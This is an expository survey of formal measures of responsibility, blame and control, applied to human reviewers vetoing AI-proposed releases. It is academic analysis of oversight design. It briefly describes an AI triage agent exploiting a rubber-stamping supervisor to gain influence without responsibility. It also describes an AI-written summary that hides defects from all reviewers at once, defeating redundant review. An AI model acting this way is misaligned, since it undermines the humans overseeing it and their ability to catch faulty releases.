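Degrees of responsibility assume that everyone knows the context and the equations. An agent who is about to act usually doesn't. Chockler and Halpern represent its uncertainty as a set of possible situations, each pairing a model M with a context u, and a probability Pr for each. The degree of blame, or expected degree of responsibility, of setting X to x for the outcome φ is then

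Σ dr(X = x, φ) × Pr(M, u)

where the sum runs over the situations and dr is the degree of responsibility in each one after the agent has acted.

Each of the ten marksmen in the firing squad has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. The probabilities are the marksman's own, so his degree of blame can be very different from his degree of responsibility. If the man with the live bullets is wrongly certain that he has blanks, his degree of responsibility is 1 and his degree of blame is 0.

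Suppose one of three reviewers knows that the AI will propose a release and thinks each colleague equally likely to veto or not. If she vetoes, she assigns probability 1/4 to being the only one to veto, 1/2 to being one of two and 1/4 to being one of three. Her degree of blame for the stop is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12. If she stays silent, the release goes out only when both colleagues are silent too, so her degree of blame for it is 1/4.

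The degree of blame depends on which beliefs the probabilities come from. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without having heard of its side effects, and they kill the patient. His degree of blame for the death is 0 relative to his actual beliefs, but it may be close to 1 relative to the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use the agent's actual beliefs, the beliefs the agent should have had, and the agent's beliefs after the event.

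When the degree of responsibility can only be 0 or 1, the degree of blame based on beliefs after the event equals the probability of necessity (PN). Suppose spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, the farmer sprays, and the neighbour catches one. On natural assumptions, one in three such colds would not have happened without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, Chockler and Halpern put the damage at $100.

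### How hard the degrees are to compute

All these cases are easy to solve by hand, but finding the smallest k in a large model can mean searching through a vast number of combinations. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take very long. Σ₂ᴾ is one level up, where even checking a proposed solution may require a search. Chockler and Halpern prove the results for responsibility and blame, building on earlier work on causes by Eiter and Lukasiewicz. Each problem is complete for the class shown, so it is as hard as any other problem in that class.

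| Task, under the original definition | Two-valued variables | Any variables |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a choice was a cause | NP | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Find its degree of responsibility | FP^NP[log n] | FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n] |
| Find its degree of blame | FP∥^NP | FP∥^Σ₂ᴾ |

FP marks problems whose answer is a value rather than yes or no. The log n means that a program needs few queries to a solver for the harder class, because it can find the degree by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. A model with a thousand variables takes about ten queries. For blame, the program can send its queries in parallel because the situations don't affect one another.

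The modified definition makes causes computationally easier to identify. Halpern shows that testing whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, even when variables have many values. Alechina and colleagues find that computing the degree of responsibility remains Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general, but identify much easier cases. If every equation can be written without negation, testing for causes takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as models grow, although finding degrees is NP-complete. If the equations also contain no "or", both take polynomial time. The veto example meets both conditions if each variable records an approval instead of a veto, because a release then requires a proposal *and* every approval. A computer can therefore efficiently assign degrees to a hundred reviewers with one veto each.

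### How people judge responsibility in groups

Whether 1/(k + 1) matches how people judge responsibility is an empirical question. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each play ten rounds of a counting game in a team with three computer players. In every round, participants saw a complex diagram for 12 seconds and counted the triangles in it. They then saw the whole team's answers and rated each player's responsibility for the win or loss from 0 to 10. In one group of participants, a team lost a round if its four players' errors added up to more than 6. In another, a team lost if any player was off by more than 2, and in a third, a team won only if at least one player was exactly right.

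Suppose that under the second rule the four errors are 4, 1, 2 and 3. Two players exceeded the limit, so correcting only one of their errors would not have saved the round. A simple counterfactual model gives everyone 0. Chockler and Halpern's model gives those two players 5 each and the others 0, while a matching model, which sets responsibility equal to error, gives 4, 1, 2 and 3. Across participants, the median correlation with the ratings was 0.61 for Chockler and Halpern's model, 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. Chockler and Halpern's model fitted 52 of the 69 participants best, and the matching model fitted the other 17 best. But participants also gave higher ratings for larger errors when the rules made the size of the error irrelevant, which degrees of responsibility can't explain.

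Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs which suggests that people do not simply split a fixed amount of responsibility among everyone who failed. A team wins only if players C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. When all four fail, C and D must both change to make A pivotal, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If only C succeeds, only D must change, and A's degree rises to 1/2. If only B succeeds, C and D must change to successes and B to a failure, so A's degree falls to 1/4. (Under the modified definition it falls to 0, since the team would have won without A if C and D had succeeded.) Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had, although three players failed in both cases and splitting a fixed amount would have given A the same blame.

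In the same experiment, when everyone failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, although all four had the same degree of responsibility, 1/3. Lagnado and colleagues propose that people also consider how *critical* a player seemed beforehand. In their simplest version, a player has criticality 1 if the team needs that player to succeed, and players who can replace one another share a criticality of 1 equally, so C and D get 1 each and A and B get 1/2 each.

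They tested this with 40 people recruited online, who judged teams in a game show. Participants first rated how critical player A was under various team rules, and the simple version's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with these ratings. They then rated A's responsibility for a series of results. When criticality was held constant, the mean rating was 82 and 90 in two cases where A was pivotal, 58 when A was one change from being pivotal, and 48 when A was two changes away. Ratings fell with distance, as predicted, but less steeply than 1, 1/2, 1/3. In two cases where A was two changes away, the rating was 31 when A was less critical and 54 when A was more critical.

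Criticality sometimes mattered more to participants than being pivotal. In two situations where all four players failed, they held player A more responsible when the team had needed all four successes than when a single success would have been enough. Yet each player was three changes away from being pivotal in the first situation and already pivotal in the second.

Degree of responsibility alone had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and adding criticality raised it to 0.90. This is good evidence for criticality but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because combining criticality with a yes-or-no test of being pivotal reached 0.89. The results were this close partly because the formula and the yes-or-no test gave very similar predictions in the situations the researchers chose.

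*Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reports another influence on responsibility judgments. Participants read about political committees voting on a policy. One group rated how important and how surprising a member's vote was, and these ratings predicted how responsible another group judged the member to be. Importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, while surprise mattered more for judgments of whether the member had acted wrongly.

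If these findings carry over to the veto example, where three reviewers let a faulty release through, people will blame each reviewer less than they would blame a sole reviewer, even though each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Any of the three could have stopped the release, so none seemed very critical in advance. Lagnado and colleagues caution that they tested only independent players under simple rules, and that chains of command may call for different principles.

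### Objections and replies

An AI's degree of responsibility is not the percentage of the control it had. The degrees in the unvetoed release sum to 4, and Chockler and Halpern don't intend degrees to be shares. Several agents can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, as the philosopher Michael Zimmerman has argued, because "fully" need not mean "solely". The law often treats responsibility this way too. If Suzy and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at once and either would have broken it, each has degree 1/2, but American courts may let the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy. If breaking it took both rocks, each has degree 1, and the owner would receive $200 if each paid the value of the bottle multiplied by their degree.

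The reply is sound, but it implies that the degrees don't measure the AI's share of the outcome. Chockler and Halpern see a difference between the only voter in a 1–0 election and one of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, though both have degree 1. They suggest that the Shapley value, which does divide an outcome into shares, might capture this difference. Participants in the experiment by Lagnado and colleagues also distinguished between pivotal players, giving more credit to one who would have stayed pivotal through more changes.

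Another proposal is to weight the variables. The degree is then X's weight divided by the combined weight of X and the lightest set of other variables that would have to change to make X pivotal. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999. They say that each person has an unweighted degree of 1/2, but this seems to be a mistake. Removing either load would have saved the porch, so both people are pivotal and have degree 1, even with weights, because nothing else needs to change. Weighting does distinguish them if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Each load is then enough to collapse it, and the weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1.

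The dependence on the choice of variables causes more trouble when we compare people with machines. Suppose an automatic monitor and a team of three reviewers all block a release. If the model has one variable for the whole team, the monitor and the team each have degree 1/2. If the model has a variable for each reviewer, the monitor's degree drops to 1/4. Adding the order of review to the model can also change the degrees. When the first of two vetoes closes the file, the second reviewer has degree 0 instead of 1/2, as Billy does.

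Even the range of values a variable can take in the model can affect what counts as a cause. In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the earlier definitions, the second company is a cause only if the model allows the first to have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms.

Defenders of the approach regard this as a merit, because it shows what a dispute is about, and once the parties agree on the variables, the world determines the equations. That is less reassuring when one party draws up the model. Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at building models that favour their own side. Fixing the variables in advance is a better safeguard. Alechina and colleagues show how to derive a causal model directly from a team plan that lists the tasks, who will do each and what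 each requires. A human and an AI system working from such a plan would have agreed on the variables before anything went wrong.

The degrees also depend on the number of changes, regardless of how likely each change was. Suppose a strict reviewer vetoes nine releases in ten, a lenient one vetoes one in a thousand, and today both veto. Each has degree 1/2, though the lenient reviewer's veto was very probably redundant and the strict reviewer's was almost certain to be decisive. Degree of blame takes these probabilities into account. If each reviewer knows how often the other vetoes and that the AI will propose, the strict one's degree of blame for the stop is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1/2, or 0.9995, and the lenient one's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2, or 0.55.

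Unlikely alternatives can also create responsibility where most people see none. In a well-known example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. A reviewer who registers a veto against a release that the AI never proposes is in the same position. Her veto would have mattered if the AI had proposed the release, so she has degree of responsibility 1/2 for nothing going out.

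*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) treats the lack of any such consideration as a serious defect and corrects it by adding a theory of what normally happens. A later version by Halpern and Hitchcock counts a contingency only if it is at least as normal as what actually occurred. The reviewer's veto would then carry no responsibility if the AI would never normally propose such a release. Someone still has to rank the contingencies by normality, and the parties could also disagree about that ranking.

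A degree of responsibility describes a single past event. A reviewer has the same power to block releases every day, but her degree may be 1 on Monday, when she vetoes alone, 1/3 on Tuesday, when two colleagues also veto, and 0 on Wednesday, when she stays silent and someone else vetoes.

Part of the answer is to calculate responsibility before the event. Degree of blame already does this, using the agent's own forecast. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) applies yes-or-no definitions to joint plans, which one can examine before anyone acts. Its test for *contributive* responsibility resembles Mu and Najib's coalition test but uses planned actions instead of strategies. If all three reviewers plan to veto, each is contributively responsible for the stop, even though the vetoes are redundant. But a reviewer who plans to stay silent while a colleague vetoes is not contributively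 responsible for it, even though she could have blocked the release alone.

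## Redundant vetoes and outcomes no single human can change

When an AI proposes a release and all three reviewers veto it, the reviewers together control the outcome, because the release would go out if all three stayed silent. But no single reviewer is pivotal, since the other two vetoes would still block the release. Each reviewer considered alone therefore seems to have no control over the outcome.

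So far, a single veto has been enough to stop a release (the one-veto rule). A company might instead require two vetoes out of three, so that one overcautious reviewer can't block a release (the two-veto rule). If all three reviewers veto, nobody is pivotal under either rule, but each reviewer could have stopped the release alone only under the one-veto rule.

### Necessary elements of a sufficient set

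Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act, which is a test of counterfactual dependence. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give an example where this test fails. Three people walking in the woods find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Lifting the trunk takes two people, but all three lift it. No one person's effort is necessary or sufficient for the rescue, so testing for either implies that none of the three helped to cause it.

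Braham and van Hees adopt a solution from the legal scholar Richard Wright, the *NESS test*, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event c is a cause of an outcome if there is a set of events such that

- c belongs to the set, and everything in the set actually happened;
- the set is sufficient for the outcome;
- the set would not be sufficient without c.

Under the one-veto rule, each reviewer's veto is a sufficient set by itself, so all three vetoes pass the test and count as causes. Under the two-veto rule, any two vetoes are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone, so all three are again causes. In the lamp case, the two switch settings are also sufficient only together, so each is necessary to the pair.

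The requirement that everything in the set actually happened is debatable. Suppose a release stops if both security reviewers veto it or both legal reviewers do, and today both security reviewers and one legal reviewer veto. Under the requirement, the legal reviewer's veto isn't a cause, because it would have been decisive only alongside a second legal veto that nobody cast. *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2008) compares such a vote to drinking wine that a poisoner forgot to poison. But it also notes that the test already involves imagining that some people voted differently, so if it is legitimate to imagine a veto away, it may be legitimate to imagine one added. The paper tentatively concludes that this depends on whether staying silent is an act like any other or merely a failure to act. In a process where silence lets a release through by default,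 the requirement seems right.

Some versions of the test also require every element of the set to be necessary. This doesn't change who counts as a cause in a vote, but it can change how much each person counts as contributing, which Braham and van Hees measure by counting the sufficient sets to which that person was necessary. Suppose a senior reviewer's veto is worth two points, two junior reviewers' vetoes are worth one each, and three points stop a release. If all three veto, the senior reviewer is necessary to three sufficient sets, one with each junior and one with both. Each junior is necessary to only one. The stricter version excludes the set of all three, because neither junior is necessary to it, so the senior reviewer's count falls to two. Braham and van Hees prefer the weaker version for measurement.

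Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, translates the test into structural causal models. A set is sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. The test works when two assassins' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same instant, but it detects only direct causes. Suppose a reviewer's veto takes effect through an entry that an AI agent makes in a log. Her veto doesn't guarantee the stop for every possible log entry, so only the log entry passes the test. Braham and van Hees avoid this problem by letting people's choices determine the outcome directly, with no intermediaries. Beckers argues for a modified test that can also detect causes that act through intermediaries.

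The NESS test has been well received among lawyers. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, judged that no critic had undermined the central thrust of Wright's theory. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts aware of it increasingly do too, though he is assessing his own theory. He also separates causation from legal responsibility and liability. Control needs to be separated from causation as well, because all three vetoes pass the NESS test under both rules, but only the one-veto rule lets a reviewer stop a release by herself.

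### One reviewer or one team

A simple way to recover the humans' joint control is to treat the three reviewers as one agent that either blocks or allows a release. This agent is pivotal whenever the AI proposes a release, whichever rule the reviewers follow.

That correctly answers whether humans could have changed the outcome, but it leaves out a good deal. A team of three reviewers who can each veto a release gets the same result as a team of three in which two must agree to veto. If one reviewer is absent and another is distracted, only the first team can still block a release. Whoever does the measuring also chooses the group. The AI and the reviewers, treated as one agent, control every release completely, but that doesn't show how much of the control was human. People who never speak to each other may also be unable to choose jointly.

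So it makes sense to measure individuals and groups separately, as Heitzig and Hiller (2020) do in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*. The individual figures needn't add up to the group's, just as degrees of responsibility needn't. On some views, two people who shoot a third at the same moment may each be more than half as responsible as a lone gunman.

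Heitzig and Hiller also replace the NESS test with the idea that a choice contributes to an outcome by raising its probability. Braham and van Hees reject this approach because of an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone plants unreliable bombs on two aeroplanes, only one goes off, and a newspaper runs a headline about an airline bomb disaster. The other bomb made the headline more likely but didn't cause it. Heitzig and Hiller would still hold people responsible for such risks, because otherwise people could avoid responsibility by appealing to luck. In their view, someone who throws a stone at a window without knowing whether another person has already broken it is fully responsible.

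By the same reasoning, a reviewer who vetoes without knowing what her colleagues did is fully responsible for stopping the release, even if they vetoed too. This is a defensible view of praise and blame, but it overstates her control over what happened if her colleagues also vetoed. Her veto might have made a difference, but the release would have been stopped without it.

### Power to prevent and power to initiate

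Voting researchers have long measured how much influence a rule gives each voter before anyone votes. The best-known index, due to Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf, is the probability that a voter would be pivotal if everyone voted by tossing a fair coin. The sociologist James Coleman split this into two measures. A voter's *power to prevent* is the probability that she could have stopped a proposal, given that it passed. Her *power to initiate* is the probability that she could have got a proposal passed, given that it failed.

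In the veto example with three reviewers there are four parties, and so 2⁴ = 16 equally likely combinations of choices. Let ω be the number of combinations that lead to a release, and let η be the number of those in which a given party could have stopped it by choosing differently. Then

Penrose–Banzhaf = η/8, power to prevent = η/ω, power to initiate = η/(16 − ω)

Under the one-veto rule, only one combination leads to a release, and every party could have stopped it, so η = ω = 1. Under the two-veto rule, four combinations lead to a release. The AI could have stopped it in all four, but each reviewer could have stopped it only in the two where exactly one other reviewer had vetoed.

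| | Penrose–Banzhaf | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-veto rule, AI or any reviewer | 1/8 | 1 | 1/15 |
| Two-veto rule, AI | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Two-veto rule, any reviewer | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Someone with a veto has complete power to prevent because no release can happen without her consent. But she has little power to initiate one, because when a release fails, usually someone else has objected or the AI never proposed it. She is the only obstacle in one of the fifteen combinations that end without a release, so her power to initiate is 1/15. With ten reviewers, each would still have a power to prevent of 1, but a power to initiate of only 1/2047.

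The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures, so it hides the imbalance between them. It can also mislead about oversight, because switching from the one-veto rule to the two-veto rule doubles each reviewer's index, from 1/8 to 1/4, even though she can no longer block a release alone. The power to prevent is the relevant measure of whether humans can stop an AI's proposal.

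Felsenthal and Machover also use the power to prevent to measure responsibility after the event. They consider only the people who voted for the outcome and calculate the fraction of winning combinations among them in which a given voter would have been critical. If three reviewers veto under the one-veto rule, seven combinations of their vetoes would have stopped the release. Each reviewer is critical only in the combination where she vetoes alone, so her responsibility is 1/7. Under the two-veto rule it is 2/4, or 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for the same cases are 1/3 and 1/2. The rule that gives a reviewer more power beforehand thus gives her less responsibility when all three veto. Felsenthal and Machover treat these numbers as absolute amounts, while Braham and van Hees scale theirs into shares of a total.

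Real reviewers don't vote by coin toss, and Felsenthal and Machover offer their measure only as a benchmark for when nothing else is known about the voters. If the AI always proposes and each reviewer independently vetoes one release in ten, a reviewer's chance of being pivotal is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, not the 1/8 that coin tosses give. But her power to prevent under the one-veto rule is 1 however people vote, as long as some releases go out.

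### When another reviewer adds control

None of these indices accounts for whether the reviewers can tell a bad release from a good one. Suppose each reviewer misses a bad release with probability 0.2, independently of the others. Under the one-veto rule, a bad release gets out only if every reviewer misses it, so the probability falls from 0.2 with one reviewer to 0.2³ = 0.008 with three.

Now suppose that all three rely on the same AI-written summary, which hides the defect in one bad release out of five. Each reviewer still misses 20% of bad releases, so her individual record looks the same as before. But they all miss the same ones, so the probability that all three miss a bad release is 0.2, the same as with one reviewer.

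Even partial reliance on a shared source removes much of the protection that multiple reviewers provide. Suppose the summary conceals the defect in only 10% of bad releases, and the reviewers make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each still misses 20% of bad releases overall. The probability that all three miss the defect is then about 0.101, nearly thirteen times the figure for independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers who read the same summary could not bring this probability below 0.1.

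Extra vetoes also have a drawback, since reviewers sometimes object to good releases. The results below assume that each reviewer does so with probability 0.1.

| | One reviewer | Three, one-veto rule | Three, two-veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad release gets out, independent mistakes | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.104 |
| Bad release gets out, identical mistakes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Good release fails, independent mistakes | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.028 |

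The two-veto rule stops far fewer good releases but lets through thirteen times as many bad ones. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

These figures also show why being pivotal is a poor guide to redundant oversight. When the system works as intended, it nearly always produces an outcome that no individual could have changed. With three independent reviewers under the one-veto rule, two or more veto 89.6% of bad releases, and in those cases nobody is pivotal. Exactly one reviewer vetoes in only 9.6% of bad releases.

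By contrast, when reviewers who share a summary let a bad release through, each is pivotal, as with any release that nobody vetoes. Each can block a release just as an independent reviewer can, but the third reviewer's policy never changes the result because she vetoes only when the others do. An organisation that only counts its reviewers, or checks that each has a working veto, will not notice this difference. It would have to compare their mistakes, or give some of them information that the AI didn't produce.

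### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

Several computer scientists have asked whether a decision procedure can always leave exactly one agent responsible for the outcome. They call an agent *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point in the process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. This is stricter than being pivotal, which takes the others' actual choices as given. A *responsibility gap* is an outcome for which no agent is counterfactually responsible, and *diffusion of responsibility* occurs when two or more agents are counterfactually responsible for the same outcome.

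The one-veto rule produces both diffuse responsibility and responsibility gaps. When a release goes out, responsibility is diffuse because the AI and all three reviewers could each have prevented it. When all three reviewers veto, there is a gap because none of them could have guaranteed a release. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) finds the same pattern in the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn keys twelve feet apart at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, but if the country is under attack and no missile is launched, nobody is responsible for the failure to respond.

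Having people act in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, sometimes closes a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a dance contest that disqualifies any team without a man and a woman in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose red, white or blue. If they choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee a match, so no one is responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses first, each man can match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, and she alone is responsible if she matches neither.

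In other cases, the order of decisions doesn't help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Their vetoes were redundant, so neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner lived. If the board decides first and refuses, the gap remains, because the board couldn't have secured clemency alone and the governor can't overrule it. Changing the order also can't remove diffusion that exists when people act simultaneously, because each agent who could prevent the outcome still can.

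Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that when agents act in turn and see everything that has happened, every procedure without diffusion of responsibility is an *elected dictatorship*. This means that every possible course of events reaches a point where some agent is a *dictator*, able to guarantee any of the possible outcomes from there. In a procedure without diffusion that has only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

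The two-agent result follows from the general one. Every course of events produces a dictator, so the two agents are in effect playing a game to become dictator first. In a finite game where one player must win and nothing is hidden, one player always has a winning strategy. That player can therefore guarantee any outcome from the beginning.

In the lamp example, if the human sets her switch first and the AI sees it before setting its own, there is no diffusion, but only because the AI decides whether the lamp is lit. In the veto example with one reviewer, the AI and the human are both responsible for a release. To end this diffusion, the company would have to let one of them decide alone, for instance by turning the AI's proposal into advice that the human can ignore.

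With three agents, a procedure can avoid diffusion of responsibility without a dictator at the start. Naumov and Tao's example involves a colonial assembly, a governor and a king, but the same structure works with an operator, an AI that triages cases and a supervisor. The operator sends a case to the AI or the supervisor. If the supervisor receives it, she makes the final decision. If the AI receives it, it either returns the case to the operator or passes it to the supervisor, and that person makes the final decision. One person is responsible for each result, and it is never the AI. Yet if the AI knows that the supervisor approves everything, it can get a case approved by sending it to her, so it can have a great deal of influence without being responsible for any result.

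Naumov and Tao prove that when the decision is between yes and no and nothing about the earlier steps is hidden, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. A dean who may decide a question or hand it to a committee is responsible for the result either way, since she could have settled it herself. The committee members vote by secret majority ballot and are never individually responsible, which is the only reason their ballot has no diffusion. The equivalence fails with three options. If an AI narrows three options down to two and a human picks one, the human can always avoid whichever option she ends up with, so there is no gap, although neither party can guarantee a particular option. When agents don't know what others have done, the procedures without gaps form a class strictly between two variants of elected dictatorship.

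Jiang and Naumov get a less discouraging result by counting only bad outcomes. In their setting, each agent acts once in a fixed order, and many procedures avoid both gaps and diffusion. However, their proof implies that in all of these procedures, the first agent able to guarantee a safe outcome must also settle the matter, so that no later action can change it.

This condition rules out most human oversight. An AI that proposes releases can guarantee that no bad release goes out by proposing nothing, so diffusion could be avoided only if the reviewers after it had no influence. Three independent reviewers reduce the risk from 0.2 to 0.008, but their involvement also makes four parties responsible for the occasional bad release that gets out. Where mistakes can do serious harm, diffusion seems well worth accepting, and an organisation can still name one person in advance who has to answer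 for failures.

Checking a procedure for these problems can be difficult. A table of every combination of actions doubles in length with each added yes-or-no agent, so Jiang and Naumov assume that a logical formula describes the procedure. Deciding whether the procedure avoids diffusion is then Π₂-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question of the form "for every choice of these variables, is there a choice of those such that the formula is true?" Deciding whether it avoids gaps is Π₃-complete, which adds a second "for every" after the "is there". Surprisingly, checking for both at once is only Π₂-complete, no harder than checking for diffusion alone. These are worst-case results, and a simple veto rule is easy to check by hand.

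### Whether a group can be responsible when no member is

Some philosophers conclude from such gaps that the group itself must be responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued that an organised group can be an agent with its own judgments, using cases where those judgments differ from its members'. Suppose a company releases software only if it passes both a performance check and a security check, and three reviewers vote on each check separately.

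| | Performance is fine | Security is fine | Would release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | yes | no | no |
| Second reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Third reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | |

Both checks pass by two votes to one, so the software goes out, although two of the three reviewers think it shouldn't. If it causes harm, the first and second reviewers can each say that they voted honestly on both questions and opposed the release. Holding only the third responsible seems unfair, since she couldn't have passed either check alone. List and Pettit think that refusing to hold the group responsible in such cases would let people avoid accountability by organising themselves in the right way.

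The opposing view is that groups act only through their members, so a gap shows that the definition of individual responsibility is too narrow. Whether there is a gap here depends on the definition. Counterfactual responsibility leaves one, because none of the reviewers could have guaranteed that the software was held back. Under the NESS test, all three reviewers were causes of the release, because each of the four "yes" votes was necessary, given the others. Each reviewer was also pivotal, though the first two could have stopped the release only by voting against what they believed about one of the checks.

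Formal work on such cases suggests that individualists have to give something up. Naumov and Tao report in their paper on gaps that Braham and van Hees later proved that a procedure of this type with no gaps must be a dictatorship, unless it allows "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. In the example, the first and third reviewers would be responsible for the performance check and the second and third for the security check, but nobody would be responsible for the release as a whole. Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte instead base responsibility on whether people made their best effort, and their description of gap-free procedures doesn't mention dictators.

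Joint control is easier to establish than group responsibility because it doesn't require the group to be a moral agent. Suppose three reviewers veto a release. In the causal model, the release would have gone out if all three had stayed silent, but that doesn't settle whether they could have brought this about together. If they met before voting, they could have agreed to let the release through. If they voted separately and never talked, each could have withdrawn only her own veto, and the other two would still have blocked the release.

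## Dividing a joint outcome into shares

When an AI proposes a release and no reviewer vetoes it, the AI and the reviewers bring about the release together, but that doesn't tell us how much of the control the humans had. A percentage has an obvious meaning when a lottery settles the decision. Heitzig and Hiller discuss a voting method called random dictator, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides. A group of m voters out of N then controls exactly m/N of the winning probability, however the others vote. Suppose a company decides on releases by such a lottery, giving a human three tickets and an AI system seven. The human's choice changes the probability of release by 0.3 whatever the AI chooses, so it makes sense to say that she has 30% of the control.

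Dividing a joint outcome into shares requires a total, a baseline and a rule. Here the total is the probability of release if both parties favour it, which is 1, and the baseline is the probability if both refuse, which is 0. The rule assigns each party the change in probability that its own choice makes. It fails in both running examples because the shares add up to more than 100%. In the lamp example, each party's choice changes the outcome completely, so the human and the AI would get 100% each. In an unvetoed release with three reviewers, the shares would total 400%.

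### The Shapley value

Researchers usually turn to the *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose was to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together. The calculation starts from a value v(C) for every coalition C, which represents what C achieves by itself. The agents then join one at a time, and each is credited with whatever it adds on joining. An agent's share is its average credit over all possible orders:

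share of i = Σ [ |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(J ∪ {i}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions J that don't include i, and n is the number of agents. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J join before i.

To apply this to an outcome, let v(C) be 1 if the choices C's members actually made were enough to guarantee the outcome, and 0 otherwise. When none of n reviewers vetoes a release, only the AI and all n reviewers together guarantee it, so whoever joins last raises v from 0 to 1. Each party is last equally often, so each gets 1/(n + 1). In the lamp example, the human and the AI get 1/2 each.

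Shares can also be unequal. Suppose again that a senior reviewer's veto is worth two points, two junior reviewers' vetoes are worth one each, three points stop a release, and all three reviewers veto. In four of the six possible orders, the senior reviewer's veto brings the total to at least three points, so her share is 2/3. Each junior's veto does so in one order, for a share of 1/6. The senior reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1, and each junior's is 1/2.

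The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions, or *axioms*:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: agents who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: when two division problems are combined, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two problems.

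Peyton Young later showed that one condition, *strong monotonicity*, can replace the last two. It requires that if an agent contributes at least as much to every coalition in one situation as in another, its share is at least as large in the first situation as in the second.

The Shapley value also takes account of how many sets of changes would make a choice pivotal, whereas the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), depends only on the smallest such set. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), which assigns responsibility to the states of a system instead of to agents, points out that the degree therefore gives an odd ranking, in which a state that is decisive in one group of three comes above a state that is decisive in hundreds of groups of four. The Shapley value reverses this ranking.

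Some researchers instead use the Banzhaf index, which gives every coalition equal weight. In the veto example with three reviewers, each of the four parties has a value of 1/8. These values add up to 1/2 rather than 1, so they are not shares of the whole.

### Blame for what a group could have prevented

The Shapley value divides whatever total one gives it. One candidate for the total is blame. Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of blameworthiness for a single agent in 2018, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, restate in slightly simplified form. It begins with how much more likely the agent believed the outcome φ would be under its actual action a than under an alternative a′:

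δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′)))

The definition then reduces this difference if the alternative would have cost more:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is larger than any of the costs and determines how much they matter. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives.

In the earlier example, a reviewer stays silent about a release the AI has proposed, believing that each of her two colleagues is as likely to veto it as not. Her δ is 1/4, the same as her degree of blame. If a veto would have cost her 20 more than silence and N is 100, her blameworthiness is 1/4 × 80/100 = 0.2. As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, one can use the beliefs an agent should have had instead of her actual beliefs.

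This definition gives implausible results when many people cause a harm together. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish. His restraint would change almost nothing, so his blameworthiness is close to 0, although the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

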